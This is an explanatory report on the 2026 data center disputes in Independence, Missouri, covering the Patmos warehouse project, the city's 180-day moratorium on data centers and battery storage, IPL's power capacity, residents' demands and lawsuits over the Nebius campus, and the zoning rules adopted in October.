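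Mufflers reduce the diesel generators' noise to about 93.6 decibels at 23 feet, which Patmos compares to a riding lawnmower. In open air, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If Patmos' figure is for one generator, a neighbor 184 feet away would hear about 76 decibels, and one 1,500 feet away would hear about 57, close to the level of ordinary conversation. Several generators running together would be louder, while hills and buildings would reduce the noise. Patmos says nearby homes won't hear the generators because of the distance and terrain.

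Patmos would test the generators monthly, during business hours and after school. Under the current plan, neighbors would rarely hear them, mostly during power outages. The noise would matter much more if Patmos started generating its own power because the city didn't have enough.

### Jobs and construction

About 10 Patmos engineers would work on site at first, with starting salaries of $80,000 to $90,000. Patmos also expects to hire security and maintenance contractors, which it estimates will cost about 3 percent of its investment, or roughly $3 million, a year.

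Ten jobs is few for a building this size. Rowland's forecast for the whole business park averages about four jobs per acre, which would mean a little over 100 on the warehouse's 26-acre lot. But this comparison makes the warehouse look like a better source of jobs than it has been, because the forecast jobs haven't appeared and the building has stood almost empty.

The construction figures are harder to believe. Patmos says that about $60 million of its initial investment is labor, mostly union, and that the work will take five to six months. If an hour of labor costs $100 with benefits and overhead, $60 million buys 600,000 hours, or about 600 people working full time for six months. The total may include engineering and factory work done elsewhere, in which case much of the money may not go to workers in Independence.

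### What residents objected to

The questions on Patmos' page, which probably reflect concerns it had been hearing, cover grid strain, water, generators and the project's connection to Nebius. One question is about Flock cameras, which read license plates for police departments. Patmos replies that it has no connection to Flock or mass surveillance and would support residents who opposed intrusive policies.

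Patmos says an American internet infrastructure company, which it can't yet name, has a long-term agreement to use the data center. It presents the agreement as protection against a failed speculative project, but residents can't judge the tenant's finances without knowing who it is.

Many residents had already complained that the Nebius deal moved too fast, so it didn't help that Patmos introduced itself at an online meeting held at short notice. The company later conceded that this was "not ideal" and invited residents to an in-person town hall on July 30.

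Moorehead's objection that Nebius and Patmos would benefit from the same zoning is stronger than most of the complaints about size. Patmos' first phase is about 2 percent as large as Nebius, and the effects on water and noise that the company promises on its web page are modest. When a data center is a use by right, however, the city can enforce its general codes but can't hold the owner to a promise of 10,000 gallons a day unless that promise appears in a permit or contract.

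### Why the moratorium didn't stop it

In June, before the council voted on the moratorium, Patmos' vice president of strategic growth, Monica Brisimitzakis, said the project was already under way and a pause wouldn't affect it. Patmos says it has submitted and paid for the necessary permits, which the city's planning department is reviewing. The timing supports Patmos' position, because Oladimeji had reported the $107 million figure from the permit applications by June 29, so the company must have filed at least some of them before July 6.

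The City of Independence's *Data Center BESS Moratorium FAQs* name Nebius as exempt and don't mention Patmos, but the exemption for projects already submitted should also cover a project that has permit applications on file.

That status lets city staff keep working on the applications. It doesn't require them to approve plans that violate the building or fire code, or require IPL to supply 17.5 megawatts. It also may not cover the whole project. If Patmos has applied only for the first phase, an expansion to 52 megawatts would need new permits, which the city could treat as a new application.

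Patmos may also need council approval under the October zoning rules, because its first phase is more than three times the five-megawatt threshold that Tony's Kansas City noted. An exemption from a pause on applications doesn't automatically entitle a project to the zoning rules in force when it applied. Patmos can use the building as a data center by right if the old rules apply, but the council can refuse approval if the new ones do.

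### Why the council has a vote on the lease

Palmer described the measure on the October 19 agenda as an ordinance related to bringing a second data center to the Little Blue Valley. Ledonne said the vote planned for November 16 was on a lease. Both were probably describing the same measure, since a council can approve a lease by ordinance.

Patmos is buying a private warehouse but needs a lease from the city, probably because of the building's existing tax break. In 2024, Cushman & Wakefield advertised the property with a "tax abatement in place for 20 years". If that abatement is a Chapter 100 deal like the one for Nebius, the city holds title to the warehouse and NorthPoint is legally the city's tenant. To sell the building with the tax break intact, NorthPoint would have to transfer its lease to Patmos, and the city would normally have to consent.

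NorthPoint has also used this structure in Belton, another suburb of Kansas City, where it developed a business park of three buildings, each with its own bonds. For the third building, the council considered an ordinance to issue bonds and sign a lease with a NorthPoint affiliate, according to the City of Belton's *June 23 2020 Council Agenda Packet* (2020).

Patmos has said it is "not pursuing any local subsidies or tax abatements". That could be true of new incentives even if Patmos inherited an old abatement with the building. The old abatement might not cover Patmos' computers, which would probably be worth more than the warehouse. Residents would need to see the lease to know how much tax Patmos would pay.

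If the vote is about transferring a Chapter 100 lease, a refusal might not stop the project. The City of Independence explains that a company can take back ownership once it has paid off the bonds. NorthPoint might therefore be able to end the lease early and sell the warehouse without the tax break. Patmos would then pay more tax but wouldn't need the council's consent to a lease.

The council may get more from the vote by bargaining. In return for its consent, it could ask Patmos to accept a daily water limit, a noise limit at the property line and a ban on using generators as the main source of power. Patmos has already said it can meet most of these terms, so it would have trouble explaining a refusal.

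### Two postponements

The vote was postponed on October 19 and November 16, which frustrated neighbors, and was still pending on December 5, 2026. The council has usually held its regular meetings on the first and third Mondays of the month, so the likely dates for the vote are December 7 and 21.

Patmos could still meet its schedule despite the delays. Baxtel lists the site as planned for 2027, with expansions through 2028, and a six-month conversion could fit if the city settled the permits, lease and power supply early in 2027. Patmos also has other places to build. On November 13, three days before the second postponement, it announced that it had bought a former Walmart in Fairfield, Alabama, for a data center that will start at 20 megawatts.

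## The 180-day moratorium: what it stopped, what it exempted and what the city would study

The moratorium grew out of demands to stop Nebius. At the council meeting on June 15, 2026, several speakers asked for a one-year moratorium on the company's $6.26 billion tax break, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting 6/15/26* (2026). They wanted independent reviews of the project's finances and environmental effects, and community benefits the city could enforce. A week later Brice Stewart, whose district contains the Nebius site, proposed a much narrower 180-day pause on new data centers.

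### From the study session to the vote

Stewart made his proposal at the study session on June 22. Govly reported that several people spoke in favor, arguing that the city needed clearer, more modern zoning to protect residents. The Jackson County Legislature also adopted a 180-day pause, according to KSHB's *Jackson County Legislature approves 180 day moratorium*. Independence does its own zoning, so the county's pause didn't cover land inside the city.

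*Independence City Council will consider 180-day moratorium on data center, battery projects* (Palmer, 2026) reported on the afternoon of July 6 that the city's measure also covered battery storage. Govly's summary of the June 22 session mentions only data centers, so the council may have added batteries after that session. The county's pause covered both data centers and battery storage.

The council had expected to take up the resolution on July 20 but voted two weeks sooner. The city exempted anything a company had submitted before the vote, so the earlier date gave developers less time to file. A developer who heard about the proposal on June 22 had 14 days instead of 28.

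The vote was unanimous, although members had split 5–2 over Nebius in March. The moratorium took nothing away from Nebius and broke no contract, so members who had approved the tax breaks could support it without changing their position on the campus.

### What the city stopped

For 180 days, the City of Independence would not accept, process or issue "certain City permits, licenses and applications" for new data centers and battery storage facilities. The pause covered both building permits, which allow a company to construct or convert a building, and business licenses, which allow it to operate there. A company therefore couldn't avoid the pause by moving into an existing building.

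The moratorium stops new projects mainly because the city won't accept their applications. The city let staff continue to process applications already submitted, but a new company has none on file. The bans on processing and issuing probably matter mainly if someone files by mistake, or if a company needs several permits for a project and had applied for only some of them by July 6.

The city's description of the moratorium gives no minimum size, so even a one-megawatt server facility for local businesses would apparently have to wait if it counted as a data processing and hosting facility. The Seattle council's one-year moratorium applies only to data centers with an electrical capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts), according to *Seattle's data center moratorium*, a Seattle Times opinion piece that criticizes the measure. The first phase of the Patmos project would fall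 just under that limit.

A pause on applications also leaves a company free to buy land, hire engineers and talk to IPL about power. For a large data center, that preparation could easily take longer than 180 days, in which case the pause might not delay the opening.

### Nebius, a filed project and a newcomer

Nebius is the simplest case because the city exempted it by name. The city said the moratorium didn't apply to the Nebius "project", so the exemption should cover the further permits needed as construction continues on the planned campus, which will have several buildings. If the city had exempted only individual applications, it might have had to refuse later ones. A new building outside the approved plan would be harder to fit under the exemption.

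A company that had filed papers but not received approval, such as Patmos, had less certainty. Staff could keep reviewing its plans, but the city warned that submitting an application didn't mean a project could go ahead. The city would review each project according to its "specific status in the City's formal process". That leaves some room for argument about what counts as submitted. A complete set of building plans clearly does, but an early meeting with city staff or a rough site drawing may not.

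A company that bought industrial land in Independence on July 7 to build a 30-megawatt data center would have had to wait until the moratorium ended, then apply under whatever rules the council had adopted in the meantime. A day earlier, it could have submitted plans for the data center as a use by right. A company planning a 10-megawatt battery on the same land would have faced the same wait.

### Why the form of the measure matters

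Section 89.020 of the Missouri statutes lets cities adopt zoning rules to promote health, safety, morals and the general welfare. Independence cited that section when it changed its data center rules in 2024. In 2026 it described the moratorium in almost the same words, as a way to evaluate whether it needed more rules to protect "public health, safety and general welfare". The council probably relied on its zoning power, then, along with its general authority over building, fire safety and business.

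The council adopted the moratorium as a resolution, Palmer reported, but the zoning code is an ordinance. A resolution usually expresses a council's position or directs its staff, while an ordinance is a local law. Courts in Missouri and elsewhere generally hold that a council can't suspend an ordinance by resolution. State law also requires a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice, before a zoning rule takes effect. The council voted only 14 days after Stewart's proposal, so it could hardly have followed that procedure unless it gave notice before he spoke.

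This gave a newcomer a plausible legal argument that staff had to accept plans that complied with the code, which still listed data centers as a use by right in July. The city could have replied that it was briefly delaying applications and hadn't changed anyone's zoning. A court might have agreed with either side.

The company had little reason to sue. The case could easily have lasted as long as the pause, and the company would have been suing its future electricity supplier. The moratorium's legal weakness also mattered less after October 5, when the council changed the zoning by ordinance. A company that sued after that date to have its application accepted would have won only the right to apply under the new rules.

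### When the pause ends

Counting 180 days from July 6 gives Saturday, January 2, 2027. If July 6 counts as the first day, the last day is January 1, a public holiday. Either way, the first working day on which a company could file is Monday, January 4. Ledonne reported in August that the pause would last until January, which is consistent with these dates.

The city said it could extend the moratorium if it needed more time. No extension had been publicly reported as of December 5, 2026. If the council keeps to its usual schedule, it will hold regular meetings on December 7 and 21, before the moratorium expires, and could vote on an extension at either one.

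The case for an extension is weaker than it was in the summer because the council adopted its new zoning rules 91 days into the 180-day moratorium. The council would need another reason to extend it, such as unfinished work on the fire code or doubts about the power supply.

A longer pause would also carry more legal risk. In 2002 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe automatically entitled landowners to compensation, but it added that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. One 180-day extension in Independence would run to July 1, 2027, and bring the total to 360 days.

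### What the city would study

The City of Independence said it would review its zoning, building, fire, business licensing and development rules, along with public safety. Its press release also listed state regulations and infrastructure. The city did not give a separate reason for each item, but most correspond to a recognizable problem.

Zoning was the most urgent issue because the code treated a small server facility and a hyperscale campus alike. Stewart's main suggestion was a special use permit, which would let the council consider the size and location of each project.

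Building rules cover how a structure is made. A row of server cabinets weighs much more than ordinary office furniture, and cooling equipment may add weight that a roof wasn't designed to carry. Data centers also need heavy electrical equipment and fuel tanks for their generators. City inspectors can enforce only codes the city has adopted, so if a code is old, they may have no rule for newer equipment.

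Zoning and building permits mostly give the city control before a project opens. Requiring a company to renew a business license would give the city a regular chance to check whether it is keeping its promises on matters such as noise or generator testing. The license would add little if officials had no clear grounds for refusing to renew it.

The city also had to know where state law limits its choices. It can't permit what the state forbids, and the state has its own rules on air pollution from generators. But because the city owns IPL, the council sets the utility's policies and electricity rates. Independence therefore has to write its own protections for residents into those rates and into its contracts with large customers.

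### Why batteries were included

The city probably put batteries in the same review mainly because of the fire risk. Most new storage facilities use lithium-ion cells. If damage or a manufacturing fault makes a cell overheat, chemical reactions inside it can release heat faster than the cell can shed it. The heat spreads to neighboring cells and sets off the same reactions there, a process called thermal runaway. The cells also give off toxic and flammable gas.

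Firefighters can't easily put out such a fire by cutting off the air, because the reactions inside the cells don't depend on it. They often let the burning units burn out and spray water on the equipment around them. Damaged cells can catch fire again hours or days later.

Gas is a separate danger. In 2019 it built up inside a battery facility in Surprise, Arizona, and exploded after firefighters opened the door, seriously injuring several of them. In January 2025 a fire at a much larger facility in Moss Landing, California, forced more than 1,000 people to leave their homes. Its batteries were packed into one large building. Newer facilities usually put them in separate outdoor containers, spaced to make it harder for a fire to spread.

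These fires are rare, and a city can reduce the risk without banning batteries. It can require space between containers, gas detection and ventilation, and enough distance from homes to account for smoke. Linn Valley has drafted rules that would allow batteries only with fire and thermal safety plans, training for emergency responders, insurance and certification. Training looks especially worthwhile, given how the firefighters in Arizona were hurt.

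No battery project appears to have been pending in Independence, but GridStor, a Portland company, wanted to build a 200-megawatt lithium-ion facility in Liberty, a suburb to the north, on land zoned for single-family homes. City staff and the planning commission both recommended denial, according to KSHB's *GridStor battery storage facility vote delayed to October amid neighborhood concerns*. GridStor needed a special use permit, so Liberty could consider whether the site was suitable. Independence was still deciding on its own process, and a project of that size could have been proposed there next.

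Pausing battery projects had a drawback for a city short of power. A battery can charge at night and supply the grid when demand peaks, but a private company that wanted to build one in Independence and sell that service to IPL couldn't apply until January.

### How much power IPL has to spare

IPL had told the council on June 22 that it would need new capacity. To see why, it helps to separate energy from capacity.

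IPL has six generating units and makes some of its electricity with combustion turbines, but it buys most of what its customers use, according to the City of Independence's *About Independence Power & Light*. It can buy energy hourly through the regional market. It must also own or contract for enough capacity to cover its customers' highest demand, even if some of that capacity goes unused for most of the year.

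The Southwest Power Pool had required a reserve of 15 percent on top of that peak. From the summer of 2026, the requirement rose to 16 percent for the summer and 36 percent for the winter, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *2025 Electric Supply Demand Report* (2025). Independence adopted its moratorium that same summer.

IPL's customers use the most power in summer, when air conditioners are running, but a data center can use nearly as much in January as in July. The table below shows the effect on an imaginary utility with a summer peak of 300 megawatts and a winter peak of 200.

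| | Capacity needed in summer (MW) | Capacity needed in winter (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 348 | 272 |
| With a 100-megawatt data center | 464 | 408 |
| With an 800-megawatt data center | 1,276 | 1,360 |

Summer still determines how much capacity the utility needs with a 100-megawatt data center, but with an 800-megawatt one, winter does, and the 36 percent reserve applies. This probably explains the 300 megawatts of reserve in the city's plan for Nebius, since 36 percent of 800 is 288.

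IPL can't count on its neighbors for power on that scale. The Southwest Power Pool's *SPP Status Update* (2026) lists about 9,784 megawatts of capacity for the pool's Missouri utilities in the summer of 2026 and an expected peak of 8,906. The utilities could reduce that peak by 283 megawatts by having some customers cut back. The update gives a reserve margin of 7.06 percent, which appears to be the same requirement in different terms, with each plant counted only for the output the pool thinks it can rely on. If so, the utilities together had roughly 550 megawatts more than they needed. That is less than Nebius's planned load alone, and IPL would have to compete for it with every other buyer in the region.

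The shortage also predates the data center dispute. IPL reviewed proposals for 99 megawatts of new gas generation in October 2021, and its staff recommended a $70 million project in February 2022, according to headlines collected in Indy Energy's *Consensus on new utility board emerges*, a page from a local newsletter. The newsletter later described the gas turbine project as "effectively dead". It also reported that IPL would need more capacity as a member of the Southwest Power Pool.

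If the $70 million would have bought all 99 megawatts, the price was about $0.7 million per megawatt. The new Blue Valley plant is expected to cost about $2 billion for 1,100 megawatts, or $1.8 million per megawatt. The two projects may be too different to compare closely, but waiting doesn't seem to have made new capacity cheaper.

Blue Valley will also take time. The city's utility advisory board heard in May that the plant should be complete in 2029 and that equipment was hard to obtain, according to Govly's *PUAB 5/21/26* (2026). The moratorium ends in January 2027, so it can't add any power before the plant is complete. It can only keep new customers from applying while the city forecasts how much power it will be able to sell them, and 180 days is enough time for that forecast.

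### Could the city have studied without stopping applications?

Critics of moratoriums argue that cities can address concerns about data centers without halting projects. The Seattle opinion piece accepts that the city's concerns are legitimate but argues that each has a more precise remedy. It says electricity rates can make data centers pay their full cost, and separate standards can deal with water, noise and location. It also says Seattle could have carried out its impact studies "without halting a single application". In San Antonio, Councilwoman Misty Spears also argued for setting standards instead of halting projects, according to the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

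The usual argument for a moratorium is that companies would otherwise file under the old rules while the city writes new ones. St. Charles, Missouri, gave this reason for its one-year pause. It wanted to prevent nonconforming uses, which are legal when they begin and may continue after the rules change. A data center built during a study could therefore operate for decades on a site where the new rules would not allow it.

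The strength of this reply depends on when a project gains the right to be reviewed under the old rules. In Washington State, a developer who files a complete building permit application can generally have the city judge it by the rules in force that day. Companies in Seattle could have locked in the old rules by filing during the study, so the argument that a pause was unnecessary was weak there.

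In Missouri, as in most states, filing an application doesn't normally give a company a right to the old rules. It usually gains that right, called a vested right, only after it has a valid permit and has in good faith begun substantial construction or spent substantial money in reliance on the permit. The council could therefore have kept accepting applications and then applied its new rules to any project that hadn't reached that point.

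The same law suggests that the council could have paused more projects than it did. Nebius had a strong claim to continue because it had approvals and signed contracts and was already building. A company that had only filed papers had a much weaker claim, and the city could probably have included it in the pause. The council instead exempted every project already submitted. Exempting Patmos was therefore largely a choice, unless the company already held permits and had started to rely on them.

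The pause still had a purpose under Missouri law because the old zoning left staff with so little discretion. If a company's plans met the standards for a use by right, the city couldn't delay them until the rules changed, and the company could ask a court to order the city to issue the permit. The council adopted its new rules 91 days after the moratorium began. Without the pause, a developer with finished plans and an empty warehouse might have obtained a permit and begun work in that time.

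As a faster alternative, the council could have amended the table in the zoning code to require a special use permit for every new data center, and worked out the detailed standards later. The 2024 amendment went from its planning commission hearing to final passage in 41 days. A similar amendment in 2026 would have let companies keep applying while giving the council the power to refuse. But passing it would have left a gap of several weeks, and the council would have had to judge any early applications without settled standards for noise or distance from homes.

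The timing of the first draft partly supports the critics. The planning commission considered it on July 14, eight days after the vote, so staff had almost certainly started writing before the pause began. But Govly reported that the commissioners found the draft inadequate and wanted the city to use the moratorium to improve it. The moratorium made it much safer for them to vote no, because rejecting weak rules without a pause could have left the city with none when the next application came in.

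The moratorium also gave residents more time to comment. Its length matched the minimum recommended in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The guide recommends at least 180 days so that a city can notify people and involve them properly.

Opponents of moratoriums also worry about what investors will think. When Lansing, Michigan, adopted a 182-day pause in July, Jason Brown of the union UA Local 333 said it felt like being "unwilling to hear any new ideas", according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Some residents there feared that developers would go elsewhere. A pause can also become permanent. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year moratorium with a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now.

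Independence had just approved one of the largest data centers in the region and expected tens of millions of dollars a year from it, so it was not an obvious candidate for a ban. The Seattle piece describes large gains in tax revenue in Quincy, Washington, but those built up over two decades. Six months without new applications would have delayed such gains, not eliminated them.

The cost to Independence depends on whether anyone was waiting to apply, and no other company had publicly said it was. If one had been ready to build a data center the size of Patmos' first phase, a six-month delay would have cost the city's general fund about $600,000, based on Patmos' estimate of what it would pay for electricity. The city would have lost that money only if IPL had 17.5 megawatts, plus the required reserve, to sell.

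## What opponents asked for beyond the moratorium

Opponents of the Nebius campus called the moratorium "a good start" but wished it had gone further, Palmer reported on July 9. It stopped companies that hadn't yet applied but didn't affect Nebius. Crews were already working at the Nebius site, and many of the council's critics lived next to it.

### The G.U.A.R.D. Alliance and the list of demands

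Some residents had at first asked for a pause, which is roughly what they later got. On April 21, Rachel Gonzalez, one of the three residents who had sued over the referendum petition, invited supporters to a town hall with Jackson County legislators. In *TONIGHT*, an update to an online petition, Gonzalez (2026) asked supporters to help persuade the county to "PAUSE future data center projects", which it did two months later.

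The G.U.A.R.D. Alliance, a new coalition, wanted to pause both future proposals and the construction off Bly Road, Ledonne reported. Dozens of residents had met to hear from attorneys soon after Nebius broke ground in mid-May. Daniel Moorehead, the alliance's leader, said city hall had "basically rolled out a red carpet for data centers in this valley".

Residents' biggest fears included damage to their quality of life and the environment, and unknown health effects from living near a hyperscale data center, according to GovTech. A pause on future projects doesn't address these fears for people living next to the Nebius data center.

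| Demand | Who asked | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A public vote on the Nebius tax breaks | Gonzalez, Kharma Magers and Misty Vaughn | March |
| A pause that also halts construction at Nebius | G.U.A.R.D. Alliance | Between mid-May and June 2 |
| A one-year suspension of the Nebius tax break, independent reviews and enforceable community benefits | Speakers at a council meeting | June 15 |
| More protection for homes near industrial sites | Moorehead | August 17 |
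| Zoning that wouldn't admit Patmos on the terms that admitted Nebius | Moorehead | August 17 |
| More time to write the rules | Moorehead | August 17 |

### Halting construction at Nebius

The City of Independence answered that the moratorium didn't apply to Nebius because the project had already gone through the city's process. This matters a great deal legally, though it doesn't settle whether residents' complaints were justified. Stopping a data center under construction, unlike refusing one that is only planned, takes away a permission that the company has already spent money relying on.

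A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can try again. Nebius would have had a much easier time challenging a moratorium because it already owned its land and had the permissions it needed to build and operate, as KCUR reported in February.

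City building inspectors can generally stop work that is unsafe or departs from the approved plans, but only until the company fixes the problem. The council could also have tried to withhold permits for buildings that Nebius hadn't started. Nebius would have argued that its land, power contracts and site work served the whole campus, so its rights covered every building. This partial pause was probably the city's most defensible way to slow the project, but it would still have invited a lawsuit.

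A full halt would also have caused trouble under the city's own contracts. Nebius must pay full property tax if construction stops for 90 consecutive days, half the length of a 180-day pause. But the city could hardly have charged Nebius for a stoppage the city itself had ordered. The power contracts were a bigger risk. IPL had agreed to buy the new gas plant's output and was relying on Nebius to pay for it. If the city had caused the delay, Nebius might have argued that it didn't owe those payments, and residents could have had to cover them through their electricity bills.

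Even without a lawsuit, delaying the full campus by six months would cost the city's general fund about $15 million, based on the $30 million a year that the interim city manager expected. Construction workers, whose unions were among the project's main supporters, would also lose wages. Nebius doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the demand for a halt.

The speakers on June 15 had asked for a one-year moratorium on the tax break. The council couldn't suspend a signed tax deal on its own without risking a claim for breach of contract. But it could have paid for an independent review of the project's finances at any time, which was probably the cheapest of the opponents' requests. A review couldn't change the deal, but the council could use it to find out, before Nebius next needed something from the city, how much of the risk fell on IPL.

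Community benefits could become enforceable only if Nebius agreed. Mayor Kevin King promised to hold the company to its contract, but that wouldn't secure the benefits because Nebius's community benefits plan wasn't binding.

### Asking a judge instead

The alliance went to court in August to seek the halt it had demanded. A lawsuit has an advantage over a moratorium because the city may owe Nebius damages if the council breaks its contracts. Nebius would have a weaker claim if a judge found the city's approvals unlawful from the start, since it would be relying on approvals the city had no authority to give.

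A temporary restraining order would bring the quickest relief. A judge in Goodhue County, Minnesota, issued one against a $1 billion data center planned for Google after an environmental group questioned whether the project's environmental review was adequate. The developer, Ryan Companies, estimated delays could cost it about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

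Opponents in Independence face a harder task because Nebius had been building for months, while Ryan hadn't started construction. Missouri also has no general law like Minnesota's, which requires environmental reviews of many large projects, so the alliance has to rely on zoning, the city charter and open-meetings law.

It may also need money for a bond, which a Missouri court normally requires from anyone who wins such an order. The bond covers the other side's losses if the order later proves wrong. If a delay cost Nebius about 0.5 percent of its $6.6 billion construction budget, the share Ryan estimated for its own project, the loss would be about $33 million. A judge could set a much smaller bond, but even 1 percent of that loss would be $330,000.

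A case can continue after construction begins, though. In Montgomery County, Missouri, where Google and Amazon are building on a combined 1,900 acres, a judge ruled that an advocacy group could continue its challenge, according to Columbia Missourian's *Advocacy group can continue to challenge data centers* (2026). The ruling did not stop construction. Steve Jeffrey, the attorney who spoke to the alliance, represents residents in Sunshine Law suits in Montgomery County and the city of Festus, KBIA (2026) reported.

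In the Independence case, no ruling on the restraining order or the request to dismiss the suit appears to have become public by December 5.

### A public vote

Residents seeking a referendum had hoped to hold it in August, KSHB reported. Vaughn told KCUR that the city had denied their petition three times. After the judge ruled against them, the city said the decision reinforced "the balance built into our City Charter", according to KCUR. The city's explanation, which fairly reflects the judge's reading of the charter, was that it could carry out specific projects while residents could still challenge some ordinances.

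The council couldn't waive the charter, but it could ask voters to amend it. Under the Missouri constitution, residents can also propose an amendment by collecting signatures from 10 percent of registered voters. In Independence that would be about 6,976 people, twice as many as the referendum petition needed.

An amendment could, for example, require a public vote on any tax break worth more than $1 billion. It almost certainly couldn't undo the Nebius deal, because the US and Missouri constitutions limit laws that impair existing contracts.

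The city objected to a vote on the basis of its charter. Another objection is practical: companies need certainty when they sign contracts. That is a good reason not to hold a referendum on every small contract, but a much weaker reason to avoid one on a 20-year, $6.26 billion tax break, because a few months' wait is short by comparison. An election would cost money, but the recall of John Perkins cost only an estimated $164,000, and the city could save by adding the question to an election that was already scheduled.

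*'Just to give us a say'* (Bradshaw, 2026) reports that a resident in neighboring Blue Springs was seeking a public vote on future data center proposals. Holding the vote before a company has signed anything would avoid the contract problem. But a vote only on tax breaks wouldn't affect a project like Patmos, which says it isn't seeking any local ones. A special use permit would give residents more say over such a project.

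### More protection for homes

By August the city had draft zoning rules, and Moorehead asked for changes to them at the council meeting on August 17. He told Ledonne that the draft was "a far cry better" than the existing code, but he wanted more protection for people who live near industrial sites.

The draft would have kept large data centers at least 500 feet from homes. The old code required 25 feet between an industrial building and a residential lot. In open air, noise from a single machine would be about 26 decibels lower at 500 feet than at 25. The draft would also have required companies to notify neighbors within a mile before holding a neighborhood meeting. Under the old code, notice of a special use hearing went only to owners within 185 feet.

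The city had broad power to adopt such rules for new projects. If a square 20-acre industrial lot, about 933 feet on each side, had houses along one edge, a 500-foot buffer would leave a little less than half the lot for a data center. Houses along two opposite edges would leave no room for one. But the owner could still build a warehouse there, and US courts seldom order a city to compensate an owner who can still put the land to profitable use.

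The people who had complained longest would gain the least. Dawn Hahnfeld's house is a couple hundred feet from the Nebius site, well within the 500-foot distance, but the city had exempted the campus. Rules limited to data centers and batteries also wouldn't cover the gas plant planned next to the campus. If Moorehead meant protection from industry in general, the council would have to revise its standards for industrial districts, which would affect many more businesses and probably meet more resistance.

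City manager Troy Anderson thought the revised draft was "a pretty good fit" and said not everyone on either side would agree with it.

### Different terms for Patmos

Moorehead complained that the zoning that had allowed Nebius would also allow Patmos and "any other data center that wants to come in". The council could address this complaint by requiring its approval for data centers everywhere in the city, and in October it did so for larger ones. A rule written to exclude only Patmos would have been much easier to challenge in court.

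It was harder to determine whether a new rule could apply to a project that had filed before the moratorium. The city had a good argument that it could, unless Patmos already had permits and had begun substantial work in reliance on them. The financial risk was also far smaller than with Nebius. By Patmos' own revenue estimate, the general fund would lose about $1.2 million a year if the first phase never opened.

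A development company linked to Trent Overhue sought an injunction against a data center moratorium in the Springfield, Missouri, area. It argued that the moratorium was harming its business and suggested that the pause was illegal, but the court denied the injunction (Drew, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*). The denial doesn't settle whether the moratorium is legal, but the company has to wait while the case continues.

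If Patmos did need the council's approval, the council would have to give reasons a court could accept. Public anger at Nebius would be a poor reason, much weaker than a finding that IPL couldn't supply 17.5 megawatts and the required reserve.

The August draft also barred large data centers within 500 feet of schools. Patmos had promised to keep a program for Fort Osage High School students as a tenant in its building, so the rule could have disqualified the site if the city had counted Patmos as a large data center and the program as a school.

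### More time to write the rules

Moorehead also asked the council to delay its decision, and the council agreed. "We have plenty of time to work on those things," he said. The moratorium had 138 days left. City staff had released the revised draft on the Friday before the Monday meeting, so residents had only a weekend to read it.

Postponing the vote carried little legal risk, because no new company could apply in the meantime. But it worked against Moorehead's demand about Patmos. The moratorium didn't stop the city from processing Patmos' applications, so every week without new rules gave the company more time to obtain permits and start work under the old rules. The delay lasted another 49 days, until October 5. Patmos still hadn't settled its lease by then, so the risk opponents took may not have hurt them.

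Moorehead seemed encouraged by the response. He told Ledonne that he thought some council members and city staff were "now paying attention".

### The demands by November

When the council met on November 16, the new zoning rules were in force and the demand to stop Nebius was before a court. The dispute at city hall had narrowed to one building, and neighbors were frustrated when the council again postponed its vote on the Patmos lease, Ledonne reported.

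Moorehead had asked for a delay in August but was frustrated by the postponement in November. The two positions are compatible because extra time in August could improve the rules for every future data center, while the November postponement left neighbors waiting to learn whether the warehouse would become one. They may not find out even in December if the vote concerns only the transfer of an existing lease.

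## The zoning rules adopted in October 2026

The zoning rules the council adopted on October 5 began as UDO Amendment 80, which covered both data centers and battery storage. The main change is that data centers with a load above five megawatts, previously allowed by right, now need the council's approval.

### From the first draft to the vote

The planning commission considered the first draft on July 14. Govly reported that the draft's standards varied with the size of the facility. The draft also included setbacks, noise and lighting controls, and plans for removing a facility after it closed, backed by a financial guarantee. Residents questioned whether the rules were adequate and whether the city could enforce them. There were also calls for more detailed categories of data centers, especially for new types such as those that train AI models.

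The commissioners voted unanimously to strengthen the draft's financial guarantee and notice to neighbors, then voted 6–2 against recommending the amended version. They said they had too little information and wanted further study. They had just made the draft stricter, so the 6–2 vote probably didn't mean they opposed regulation.

The council postponed the revised rules on August 17, along with several other ordinances, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting 8/17/26* (2026). Staff and council members planned to spend the next few weeks explaining the proposal to residents, and the council expected to take it up again in September.

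The council adopted the rules on October 5. The blog Tony's Kansas City reported a 6–0 vote, which would be every sitting member, because John Perkins's seat was vacant. Only two of the six had voted for the Nebius tax breaks, so turnover is probably a better explanation for the vote than the blog's joke that members didn't want to be recalled as Perkins had been.

### What became law

Under the rules, the council must approve a "major" data center before a company can build it, according to the news report that Tony's Kansas City quotes. The rules don't affect Nebius. They set zoning requirements for battery storage, Palmer reported.

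It is unconfirmed whether the final ordinance kept the other provisions of the July and August drafts. The council had seven weeks after the August meeting to change or drop them.

| Subject | Proposed in the drafts | October rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Standards that vary with size (July) | "Major" means above 5 megawatts |
| Council approval | Special use permit, an option raised in June before the drafts | Required for major data centers |
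| Distance | Setbacks (July); 500 feet from homes, schools and similar places (August) | Unconfirmed |
| Noise and lighting | Controls on both (July) | Unconfirmed |
| Cooling water | Closed-loop system (August) | Unconfirmed |
| Notice | Neighbors within 1 mile, 15 days before a neighborhood meeting (August) | Unconfirmed |
| Community benefits | Agreement for projects that receive incentives (August) | Unconfirmed |
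| Removal after closing | Plan and financial guarantee (July) | Unconfirmed |
| Battery storage | Included in the amendment | Covered, but details unconfirmed |

### The five-megawatt line

The city calculates that five megawatts is enough for about 2,500 homes. A server room for local businesses would normally use far less, so it is probably still allowed by right.

The new category is broad enough to include both a 6-megawatt building and an 800-megawatt campus. That matters less than it did under the old code because the council can now judge each project separately. The approval is probably a special use permit, as Brice Stewart suggested in June. If so, the council could attach conditions, such as a limit on the hours when a company tests its generators.

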